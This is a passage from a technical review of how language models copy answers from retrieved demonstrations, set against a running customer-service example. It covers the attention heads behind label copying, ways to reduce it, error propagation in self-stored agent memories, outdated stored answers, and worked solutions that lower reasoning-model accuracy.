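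The best evidence on copying comes from two experiments that switched off attention heads. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts in which every demonstration of a given class had the same wrong label. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new question, which they called false induction heads. In GPT-J, switching off the five strongest, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong demonstrations, averaged over 14 datasets. Accuracy with right labels hardly changed. The researchers had identified these heads using only one toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, so the effect across the 14 datasets suggests that the heads copy labels in general.

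Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. The effect of switching off heads also differs between models. When Halawi and colleagues switched off all of GPT-J's late attention heads, its accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%. Doing the same to GPT-NeoX barely changed its accuracy, at 44.4% against 45.2%.

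Lyu and colleagues applied the idea to retrieved text. They paired sentences similar to the question with random labels and switched off the heads most responsible for copying. Accuracy improved most when the demonstrations were the question's nearest neighbours and least when they were more distant. This is the most direct evidence linking particular heads to the copying of retrieved answers, though it again covers only short labels and models from 2022 or earlier.

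*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes the process in more detail for three newer models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts labelled sentences with words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning the model could learn only from the demonstrations. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as praise or complaint, into the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 later heads attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. To test this, the researchers replaced one demonstration's sentence and kept its label. The ratio between the two labels' probabilities changed by a factor of about 18 when the replacement belonged to the other class, but barely changed when it belonged to the same class.

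If this also holds for questions and answers, a near-miss is dangerous when the model puts it in the same class as the new question. A model that represents both the filter and kettle questions as "return of an opened K2 product" would copy "No", but one that also represents the type of product might not. This is a guess, because Gao and Gao tested only two-class labelling, without demonstrations nearly identical to the question.

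They also found about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. Without them, the models became biased toward that label. Heads like these may be one reason order matters less in some models. Milios and colleagues ordered 20 retrieved examples by similarity on a dataset with 77 types of bank query. OPT 13B scored 85.7% with the closest example last and 73.6% with it first. For the larger and better-trained LLaMA 65B, the scores were 90.7% and 88.1%.

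### When copying helps and when it hurts

How much copying matters depends on how often the stored answer is right. Let $c$ be the copy rate, $s$ the share of stored answers that fit the new question, and $m$ the accuracy the model would have without copying. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,s + (1-c)\,m$$

Consider a model that copies a stored answer with probability $c = 0.6$ and otherwise answers correctly with probability $m = 0.8$. If the pool is full of near-misses and only half of the stored answers fit the new question, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, compared with 0.8 if it ignored the stored answers. If 95% fit, the same model's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89.

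Subtracting $m$ from both sides shows that copying changes accuracy by $c(s - m)$. Copying helps when the stored answers are right more often than the model is, and hurts when they are right less often. The table gives this change in percentage points for $c = 0.6$.

| Stored answers that fit | $m = 0.6$ | $m = 0.8$ | $m = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −6 | −18 | −27 |
| 85% | +15 | +3 | −6 |
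| 95% | +21 | +9 | 0 |

Copying therefore does more harm as models get better, provided they still copy as often. If 85% of the nearest answers in a pool fit the new question, copying them helps a model that gets 60% right by itself but adds errors to one that gets 95% right. Retrieval that improved an old model's answers may make them worse after an upgrade, even if the pool and the search stay the same.

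Real values of $s$ vary widely. Milios and colleagues measured how often the single nearest example had the right label, with ten examples of each type in the pool. It did for 85.4% of the bank queries and 75.5% of the requests in the 64-type dataset. LLaMA 7B, with 20 retrieved examples, scored 87.6% on both, which was only about 2 points better than copying the nearest example's label on the bank queries and 12 points better on the other dataset. In Liu and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, by contrast, always copying the top match's answer would have scored lower than GPT-3 did with random pairs.

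GPT-3 did much better with retrieved pairs, probably because it copied selectively. The formula still works for a selective model if $s$ is the share of copied answers that fit. Suppose 80% of the stored answers fit, and the model copies 70% of those but only 20% of the ones that don't. Its overall copy rate is 0.6, but 93% of the answers it copies are right. With $m = 0.8$ on the remaining questions, accuracy is 0.88. A model that copied just as often without regard to fit would score 0.80. Reducing copying on near-misses therefore helps more than reducing copying in general.

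The formula does not reflect that demonstrations can raise $m$ itself, by showing the model the right format or by supplying a fact that it uses properly. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore only a rough estimate of $m$, and probably too low for tasks with unusual labels.

### Which models copy and which combine

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying the closest demonstration gives a different answer from working it out. Each prompt contains a small invented language. Some lines each define one ending ("big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak"). Other lines show three of the four possible combinations on made-up words, and the model has to produce the fourth.

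For "big many wug", the right answer is "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration is "big one zud = zud-or-um", and copying its endings gives the wrong answer, "wug-or-um". The prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. The words and endings change every time, so a model can't rely on anything it memorised.

The researchers divided the copied answer's probability by the sum of the two answers' probabilities. A result of 0.5 means that the model gives both answers the same probability.

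| Preference | Models and the copied answer's share |
|---|---|
| Copied answer | Pythia 410M 0.91, Qwen2.5 0.5B 0.86, Pythia 6.9B 0.83, Pythia 12B 0.80, Pythia 1.4B 0.75, Pythia 2.8B 0.73 |
| Undecided | OLMo-2 1B 0.58, Qwen3 0.6B 0.50, Qwen2.5 1.5B 0.49 |
| Right answer | OLMo-2 7B 0.21, OLMo-2 13B 0.16, Qwen2.5 3B 0.10, Gemma-3 4B 0.09, Qwen3 1.7B 0.09, Qwen2.5 7B 0.02, Qwen3 4B 0.01, Qwen3 8B 0.00 |

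About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer. How a model was trained seems to matter more than its size. All five Pythia models, released in 2023, preferred the copied answer, including the 12B model, while Qwen3 1.7B, which is seven times smaller, did not.

A high share doesn't mean that a model often writes the copied answer. When the models had to write the word themselves, Pythia 12B produced the copied form 47% of the time and the right one 3% of the time, and a third of its answers had only one ending. Qwen3 8B wrote the right form 93% of the time. The Pythia models mostly could not build the missing word, which may be why they copied.

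Yang and colleagues checked this by deleting the lines with the closest combination. Pythia 2.8B then preferred the right answer, but Qwen3 8B's preference hardly changed. They also studied copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in training. Early on, the closest example influenced the answer more than the word in the question specifying what to produce. This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form fairly reliably at about 3.6 trillion.

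To see what training would shift the preference, they continued training SmolLM2, a small open model, and tried several kinds of text:

- **Invented-language documents.** They replaced 3% of the training text with documents that define endings and then ask about them. The copied answer's share fell from 0.82 to almost zero within 50 million tokens, and by the end the 1.7-billion-weight model wrote the right form nearly every time. Its performance on general text did not measurably suffer.
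- **Ordinary passages that define a term.** These had no such effect, even after a billion tokens.
- **A penalty on copying.** In a smaller version of the model, they penalised the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the closest example. The model still could not write the right form.
- **Definition exercises.** A language model rewrote real documents into short exercises that define a label or rule and then ask a question about it. Training on these raised accuracy on classification with made-up labels by 17.6 points on question types, 17.2 on encyclopedia topics and 3.7 on Yahoo questions. The copying preference in the invented-language test did not change.

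The result for the invented-language documents is limited because they had the same format as the test. When the researchers trained five larger models on such documents, the skill did not carry over to two other tests of combining rules. The training instead made models better at following whatever labels the prompt assigns, even when the labels' meanings are swapped. In a retrieval system, that ability could make a model more likely to follow a stored answer that doesn't fit the question.

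If newer models copy less, this partly offsets the growing harm from each copied answer. The test gives some reason to hope so, but all its models have 13 billion weights or fewer, and none of its prompts came from a search. Most retrieved prompts contain nothing that states the right answer as clearly as the test's definitions do. The test also covers only short answers, so it doesn't address the separate problem of reasoning models copying the steps of a long solution.

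### Choosing demonstrations that are harder to copy

Lyu and colleagues proposed two ways to weaken copying without retraining. Their system, Z-ICL, has no labelled examples, so it searches a large body of ordinary text for sentences similar to the question and gives them random labels. Because the labels are random, any copying is harmful.

The first change is to use the sentence next to each nearest neighbour in the original document. It usually has the same subject and style but is less similar to the question. The second is to replace the labels with synonyms. The demonstrations are labelled "good" and "bad" while the model has to answer "great" or "terrible", so it has no exact word to copy. The table shows average accuracy on six datasets from domains that the text covered.

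| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 61.0 | 43.7 |
| Random sentences, random labels | 60.7 | 50.5 |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| Z-ICL: adjacent sentences, random synonyms as labels | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| 16 randomly chosen examples with right labels | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Each change helped separately, and together they brought results within about 3 points of those with real labelled examples. On three datasets from domains missing from the text, the gap was 5 points for GPT-J and 12 for GPT-NeoX. With ordinary scoring, GPT-3 gained nothing on average over a zero-shot prompt, but it gained 4 points with the channel method.

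Both changes give up the retrieved pair's answer, which is often its most useful part. Z-ICL loses nothing by this because its labels are random, but at Larkfield, where most stored answers are right, the loss would outweigh the benefit. The changes also depend on features of classification. Someone has to choose the synonyms by hand, and "You can return an opened kettle within 30 days of delivery" has no synonym that would prevent copying while keeping the rule. A pool of customer questions also has no useful "next sentence".

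Lyu and colleagues also got good results by drawing demonstrations at random from the 4,096 nearest sentences instead of using the closest ones. This could work with any large pool, but Larkfield has only 4,000 pairs, so the shop would be choosing at random from all of them unless it drew from a much smaller set of nearest questions.

### Taking neighbours from every label

Another approach keeps the right labels and makes sure that the closest pair isn't the only answer on show. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, take the best examples from each label separately, so that every prompt contains all the labels. This resembles Tang and colleagues' method of going through the labels in turn, but Lin and colleagues also change how they rank the examples. An example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ gets the score

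$$\text{sim}(q_*, x_i) + w \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i, y_i)}}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq y_i} e^{\text{sim}(x_i, y)}}$$

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings, $n$ is the number of labels and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary similarity to the question. The second is high when the example's text lies close to the name of its own label and far from the names of the others. A review labelled "Negative" whose wording sounds positive therefore loses points, even if it closely resembles the question. Lin and colleagues introduced this term after noticing that neighbours that led to errors often lay closer to the name of the wrong label.

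They tested Gemini, Llama and Mistral models on four datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Nearest neighbours | Neighbours from every label | The same, ranked with label names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 92.7 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 68.1 | 72.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Emotion (CARER) | 57.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
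| News topics (BBCNews) | 91.2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

The gain on CoLA is large and comes mostly from showing every label. This makes sense because sentences on similar subjects may differ in whether they are grammatical, so a nearest neighbour's label is a poor guide. News articles on similar subjects usually belong to the same topic, and on that dataset ordinary nearest neighbours worked better. Forcing other topics into the prompt lowered the score by 1 to 2 points. Showing every label helps when $s$ in the formula is low and can hurt when it is high.

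Lin and colleagues reported accuracy but did not measure how often the models copied. Some of the gain may come from the models seeing every possible answer. The method also needs a fixed, preferably small set of labels with meaningful names.

### Removing the neurons that favour copying

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) change the model instead of the prompt. They count a wrong answer as a copying error if it matches one of the demonstrated answers. For example, if the prompt gives the number of vowels in "New York" as 2 and in "Lyon" as 1, a model that answers 1 or 2 for "Florida" makes a copying error.

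They used this vowel-counting task to find the neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that contribute most to such errors:

1. They collected prompts on which the model made a copying error.
2. For each neuron, they increased its value from zero to normal in 20 steps, and measured how much this shifted probability from the right answer to the demonstrated ones.
3. They set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, usually a few per cent of one layer, and chose the layer and the percentage on other vowel-counting prompts.

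They then tested the altered models on 18 simple tasks, such as forming plurals or naming capitals, with one to four demonstrations. Accuracy usually rose and rarely fell. With one demonstration, OPT-350M's accuracy at converting letters to upper case rose from 24% to 51%, and GPT-2 Small's accuracy at naming antonyms rose from 6% to 19%. Gains were smaller where the model already did well. For example, Bloom-560M's accuracy on antonyms with four demonstrations rose from 73% to 77%. Removing the same number of random neurons did not consistently help. The researchers also report gains for Llama-2 and Llama-3 on sentiment and on counting objects.

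Their definition of a copying error is loose. When a task has two labels and the prompt shows both, every wrong answer counts as copied, whatever caused it. Vowel counting has a similar problem because the answers are nearly always small numbers, so a miscount will often match a demonstrated answer by chance. The gains on the other tasks are better evidence that the neurons are harmful, since a wrong plural is unlikely to match a demonstrated one by chance.

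Removing neurons, like fine-tuning, requires access to the weights. It also applies to every question, including those where copying the stored answer would have been correct. Ali and colleagues did not use retrieved demonstrations, so their tests don't measure how much accuracy a retrieval system would lose this way.

Organisations that fine-tune their own model can choose training prompts that don't reward copying. In *Contrast Matters*, mixing random examples with the similar ones reduced blind copying and preserved the model's ability to use its context. The random examples have little to do with the question, but they take up space in each prompt.

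## What happens when stored answers are wrong

Near-misses can do harm even though their stored answers are right for their own questions, but other stored answers are wrong. Larkfield's staff will make a few such mistakes, and pools written by a model will probably contain many more unless someone checks them. Medprompt can discard its wrong solutions only because it uses exam questions with known answers.

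### Similar questions, similar mistakes

In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested retrieval from a pool without such a check. They asked GPT-3 to solve the 600 short arithmetic problems in the MultiArith dataset, with only the instruction "Let's think step by step". It got 128 wrong. They then gave it each problem again, with eight others from the set and its own solutions to them as demonstrations. The eight were either the most similar problems or random ones.

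Of the 128 problems that GPT-3 initially failed, 60 (46.9%) stayed unsolved with similar demonstrations and 33 (25.8%) with random ones. The table gives accuracy on all the problems, and on two datasets for which people wrote the solutions in the pool.

| Demonstrations | MultiArith, unchecked solutions | GSM8K, human solutions | AQuA, human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
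| Random | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Similar | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |
| Fixed, written by hand | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |

The researchers infer that similar demonstrations work when their solutions are right and mislead when they are wrong. The table supports this only weakly, because the datasets also differ and the gains on GSM8K and AQuA are small (about 5 of 1,319 problems and 9 of 254). The 128 failed problems are better evidence. Judging by the overall scores, GPT-3 also failed slightly fewer of the problems it had first solved when it was given similar demonstrations, about 43 against 50 with random ones. Similar demonstrations therefore seem to have passed on right solutions as well as wrong ones.

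One problem shows how a mistake spreads. A chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The question is how long the rest will take, and the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The similar demonstrations were the same problem with different numbers. In one, the chef has cooked 5 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. The stored solution correctly finds 48 minutes for the remaining 8, but then adds the 30 minutes already spent and answers 78. Another demonstration, with 9 potatoes, contains the same mistake.

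GPT-3 then solved the new problem as 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135. It repeated the unnecessary addition but did not copy an answer, since no demonstration had the answer 135. With random demonstrations it correctly answered 63, even though one of those was wrong too. That demonstration added the number of children in a restaurant party to the bill, a mistake with no obvious counterpart in a problem about potatoes.

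Retrieval is especially risky here because the same model wrote the demonstrations and answers the new question. If it misreads "the rest" once, it will probably misread it in every problem of that kind. When the researchers sorted the 600 problems into eight clusters by embedding, GPT-3 had failed 52.3% of the problems in one cluster. A new problem from that cluster would get about four wrong demonstrations out of eight. Larkfield's staff would probably make more scattered mistakes, unless they all followed the same faulty instructions.

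The researchers' remedy, Auto-CoT ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning before an answer), takes one demonstration from each cluster:

1. It embeds all the questions and sorts them into as many clusters as the prompt needs demonstrations, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, it starts with the question nearest the centre and has the model write a solution.
3. It accepts the pair if the question has at most 60 tokens and the solution at most five steps. In most arithmetic sets, the final number must also appear in the reasoning. If the pair fails, it tries the next question.

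Auto-CoT does not check whether a demonstration's answer is right, but its length limits help because long solutions are more often wrong. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, the limits cut the average number of wrong demonstrations from 5 to 1.7 out of 8. Auto-CoT also takes only one demonstration from each cluster, so the cluster with the most errors can supply at most one wrong demonstration. Accuracy on MultiArith rose to 92.0%, and Auto-CoT matched or beat handwritten demonstrations on all ten datasets tested.

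Wrong demonstrations from other clusters did not significantly reduce accuracy, even when they made up half of the demonstrations. This fits Z-ICL's finding that a wrong label matters most on a near neighbour.

Auto-CoT uses the same prompt for every question, which avoids spreading a mistake among similar questions but gives up the benefits of retrieval. For a Larkfield customer's question about an opened kettle, that prompt might contain one pair about returns and seven about delivery, payment and toasters.

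### Rewriting the solutions

Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, also begin with one generated solution per cluster, but then rewrite each one. Their method, ECHO, removes one demonstration from the set, shows the model the others in random order, has it solve the removed question again, and replaces the old solution with the new one. Each round repeats this for every demonstration.

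The solutions gradually take on the same layout, and some mistakes disappear. In one problem, Danny found 30 wrappers at the park and now has 57, and the question is how many he had at first. The original solution added the numbers and got 87. After one round, the new solution correctly subtracted and got 27. After 32 rounds, the answer was wrong again: 44.

GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 79.2% accuracy over the same ten datasets with Auto-CoT, 80.9% with either handwritten demonstrations or one round of ECHO, and 82.0% with four rounds of ECHO that used more demonstrations in the rewriting.

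Jin and Lu then tested whether similar demonstrations still misled the model. On arithmetic problems, they chose demonstrations from the new question's own cluster, at random, or by taking one from each cluster. They report that ECHO, unlike Auto-CoT, improved as the demonstrations became more similar to the question. Their evidence is mixed, because after one round ECHO did best with random demonstrations. They also warn that very similar demonstrations can make the rewritten solutions too narrow.

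The two experiments differ in more than rewriting. Jin and Lu's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, solved 74.5% of GSM8K without demonstrations, compared with 40.7% for GPT-3, so their pool probably contained fewer mistakes even before rewriting. Their similar demonstrations also came from the same broad cluster as the question and were not necessarily its nearest neighbours, so they were less likely to share its exact wording.

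Rewriting pulls each solution toward the pattern in the others, whether or not that pattern is correct. If three potato solutions all mistakenly add the time already spent, a model rewriting one while looking at the other two will probably add it again. I therefore expect rewriting to fix isolated mistakes but preserve the shared ones that make similar demonstrations dangerous, though neither study tested this.

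Repeated rewriting can also damage a pool of correct answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 condense solved puzzles into written lessons. They chose 19 puzzles that it could solve without help and gave it the correct solutions. When it revised its lessons after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 fell to 52.6% after ten rounds. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. These were general lessons rather than demonstrations, but in other tests keeping the original records worked about as well as condensing them. A team that has a model rewrite its stored answers should keep the originals.

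### Agents that store their own work

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task, often in several steps and with software tools. Many agents store each finished task and retrieve it as a demonstration when a similar task comes up. The pool of demonstrations then grows automatically, and a mistake in one task can become a demonstration for a later one.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini:

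- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four past records for each.
- **AgentDriver** predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 cases and retrieved one record for each.
- **CIC-IoT Agent** sorts network traffic from connected devices into 34 types, nearly all of them attacks. It had 1,200 cases and retrieved three records for each.

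The researchers measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved records, and how similar the new output was to the stored one. The measures had to suit the data. For the hospital questions, they used the cosine similarity of embeddings on the input side and a plagiarism detector for code on the output side. For driving, they compared the cars' states, and then the paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ with the formula

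$$\exp(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2)$$

which is 1 for identical paths and falls toward 0 as they separate. For network traffic, they averaged the differences between the packets' features and compared the agents' written answers by embedding.

As the pools grew, the retrieved records became more similar to the new tasks, and the new outputs became more similar to the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They found the same trend in AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

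The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks should have similar answers even if the model ignores the record. The curves also show running averages, which can rise together just because the pool is growing. For AgentDriver, the appendix describes comparing the output with the correct path. If that description is literal, the comparison measures accuracy rather than imitation.

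The effect of what goes into the pool is more convincing. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records and then followed one of several rules for adding and deleting records. The table gives the share of tasks done correctly, which for AgentDriver means with an average error below a set distance.

| Rule for the pool | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
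| Add every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete unhelpful records | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add tasks that match the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete unhelpful records | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than with the small starting pool, even though their pools grew to more than ten times its size. All three did best when they stored only correct work. The researchers call the check for correctness human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer, so real reviewers would do somewhat worse.

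A second set of AgentDriver runs tested whether the agents' own errors caused the decline by replacing the agent's path in each retrieved record with the correct one. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind this error-free version, while the agent that stored only good paths caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

The deletion rule removed a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked like the new task but led to quite different outputs. With a reliable check, deletion added 0.9 to 4.3 points. With a language model as judge, it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points, probably because the judge's mistakes led to the deletion of useful records. Deleting rarely retrieved records as well reduced EHRAgent's pool from 1,012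 records to 248, with an accuracy of 42.9%.

A better model may not solve the problem. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that recalling past runs helps agents of middling ability but makes the strongest ones worse. The copying formula predicts this when a model is right more often than the answers in its pool, though strong agents might also lose time reading records they don't need.

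### Keeping a pool correct

The best-supported rule is to check answers before storing them, and not only with the model that wrote them. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory, and a model asked to find the fault found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. A program can at least catch solutions that don't lead to their stated answer. When Zhang and colleagues created such mismatches by shuffling the answers among eight handwritten demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith fell from 91.7% to 17.0%.

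A team that can't check every stored pair could check a few from each cluster, then check all the pairs in the clusters where it finds the most errors. This is an inference from the finding that a model's mistakes are concentrated in certain clusters, and nobody seems to have tested it as a way of maintaining a pool.

Storing the source of each answer also helps. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*) examined 355 cases in which an agent with stored lessons failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without them. They traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. When they linked each lesson to the run it came from and told the agent to check doubtful lessons, the share of previously solved tasks that it failed fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Without any memory, the agent failed 9.7% of such tasks on a rerun, so many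 of these failures are due to chance. Larkfield could similarly link each answer about returns to the returns policy.

Correct answers can become outdated. Suppose Larkfield shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The 40 or so old pairs about opened appliances are still the closest matches to new questions about returns, and nothing in their embeddings shows that they are out of date. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, makes the same point about outdated knowledge in general. Customers may also assume the old rule in their questions, and Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models often accept such outdated assumptions.

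Including a date in the prompt may not stop a model from repeating outdated information. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8%, and every new error repeated the outdated version.

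This result probably overstates the problem, because the outdated facts were often true in the real world and the "current" ones were invented. For example, one invented fact was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Still, the result suggests that a system should stop retrieving an expired answer rather than show it with its date. Staff could give each answer about prices, stock or rules an expiry date when they write it, so that it leaves the pool unless someone renews it. This is again an inference.

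Similarity search is a poor way to find the conflicting pairs. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between two statements was 0.81 when one contradicted the other and 0.80 when one restated it. Embedding search had the same trouble with MathNet's near-misses. Instead of relying on similarity, Yadav stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "opened kettle, return period, 30 days", and retires the old value when a new one arrives for the same subject and relation.

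In tests with ordinary retrieval, a small model gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, and the rule reduced this to between 0% and 3%. Yadav develops a product based on the rule. The test sentences were simple templates that suit the rule, so free-form customer answers would be harder.

Stored pairs that agree with each other are worth keeping. In Yadav's tests, a version that merged near-duplicates lost details and answered 62% of questions about unchanging facts, compared with 82% for the version that kept them. Agreeing records also reduce the harm from a wrong one. In *MemDoctor*, a wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when something did.

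Deleting a wrong pair may not remove its influence if a model used it to write later answers. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that when an agent deletes a faulty rule, the runs that followed it stay in memory, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again. Their evidence for this cycle is correlational. If Larkfield stored answers that a model drafted from retrieved pairs, it would have to recheck every draft written with the wrong pair in the prompt. It could do this only if the system logged which demonstrations were used for each answer.

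## Worked solutions given to reasoning models

Checking every stored solution removes one source of error, but even correct solutions can lower accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. GPT-3 often needed an example to work in steps, but a reasoning model does so without one. A worked solution to another problem may give it a method it lacks, or may only distract it from the question.

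Published tests have had mixed results. One group found that excellent solutions to similar problems made reasoning models much worse at competition mathematics. Another found that passages from such solutions made even GPT-5 slightly better at it.

### Long solutions that lowered accuracy

Examples might fail with reasoning models only because most were written for weaker models and are too simple. To test this, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, in *From Harm to Help*. Their pool held 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. For each test question, they retrieved the problems with the closest embeddings and put one to three of them in the prompt, with R1's full reasoning.

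Three Qwen3 models and two models trained on R1's output, with roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, answered questions from two tests. These were AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On both tests, every model did worse with examples than without them, and adding more examples made the drop larger.

| Test | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
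|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

An unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models had trained on R1's reasoning and still lost accuracy.

The length of the examples probably explains part of the losses. An R1 solution in the AIME test averaged 6,142 tokens, and the longest had 13,813. The models had at most 32,000 tokens for the prompt and their own reasoning together. Three average examples with their final answers take up about 20,700 tokens, leaving around 11,000 for solving a hard problem, and three of the longest would not fit. On GPQA-Diamond the solutions were about half as long and the losses were much smaller. A single average example leaves about 25,000 tokens, so lack of room is a weaker explanation for the losses with one example.

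Wang and colleagues did not report results for randomly chosen solutions of the same length, so the drop could come from the similarity of the examples or from the thousands of extra tokens.

### Copied steps and missed methods

The evidence that similarity is a cause comes from individual answers. In step copying, a model reuses a demonstration's intermediate reasoning on a question with a different structure, as GPT-3 did when it added the time already spent on the potatoes. In an AIME example from Wang and colleagues, the retrieved problem asked for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18.

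The test question asked how many eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model carried over the two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. It skipped the actual conditions for divisibility by 22, which are that the last digit is even and the two sums differ by a multiple of 11.

The 18 is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as the mistake. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even as well as a multiple of 11. The smallest such differences are 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four of these digits add up to at least 10, so the difference is 0 and each sum is 18. The harm would have to come from what the model left out. If it forgot that the last digit must be even, for instance, it would count 4,608 numbers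 instead of 2,304. A copied step can be right by luck and still lead to a wrong answer, because the model skips the work that would have revealed the other condition.

In their other kind of failure, the model does not pick up a useful method from the example. In one test question, eight people sit in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody sits next to two others. The retrieved solution dealt with a seating rule by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. Doing the same here would have shown that the rule forbids three people in a row. The model assumed that no two people may sit side by side, which gives 9 arrangements instead of the correct 2,907. Wang and colleagues class this as failed transfer, but the example also had a "no two neighbours" restriction, so the model may have copied it.

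A physics case is clearer. The example found how far an unstable particle travels in three steps:

1. Calculate the particle's lifetime at rest.
2. Multiply by the factor $\gamma$, because a fast-moving particle lives longer as seen from the laboratory.
3. Multiply by its speed.

The test question needed exactly these steps. The model left out the middle one, so the distance it calculated was too short by a factor of $\gamma$. The error did not come from copying, and the example seems unlikely to have caused it, since it contained the missing step.

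These cases show that both failures happen but not how often, so we can't determine from them how much of the 6-to-16-point loss came from copying.

### Solving without the example in view

Wang and colleagues describe the process in two stages. Let $x$ be the question, $D$ the demonstrations, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its answer. Then

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

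so the demonstrations can mislead the model both while it reasons and while it writes the answer. A quick fix is to delete them after the reasoning stage and have the model answer from the question and its own reasoning. This beat the ordinary prompt with one example, but it still did worse than no example.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the stored solution away from the reasoning:

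1. The model sees the two questions without the solution and writes down how they are alike and how they differ.
2. It reads the stored solution and this comparison, and lists the techniques likely to carry over. The prompt tells it not to solve the new question yet.
3. It solves the new question using the comparison and the list. The example's question is still in the prompt, but its solution is not.

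An extended version then adds up to three rounds in which the model looks for a mistake in its reasoning, chooses the most useful of several proposed checks, and revises. The table shows the percentage of right answers for both versions, for the model with no example, and for a simple vote that takes the most common of 32 answers the model gives without an example.

| Test and model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | Extended version | Vote of 32 |
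|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
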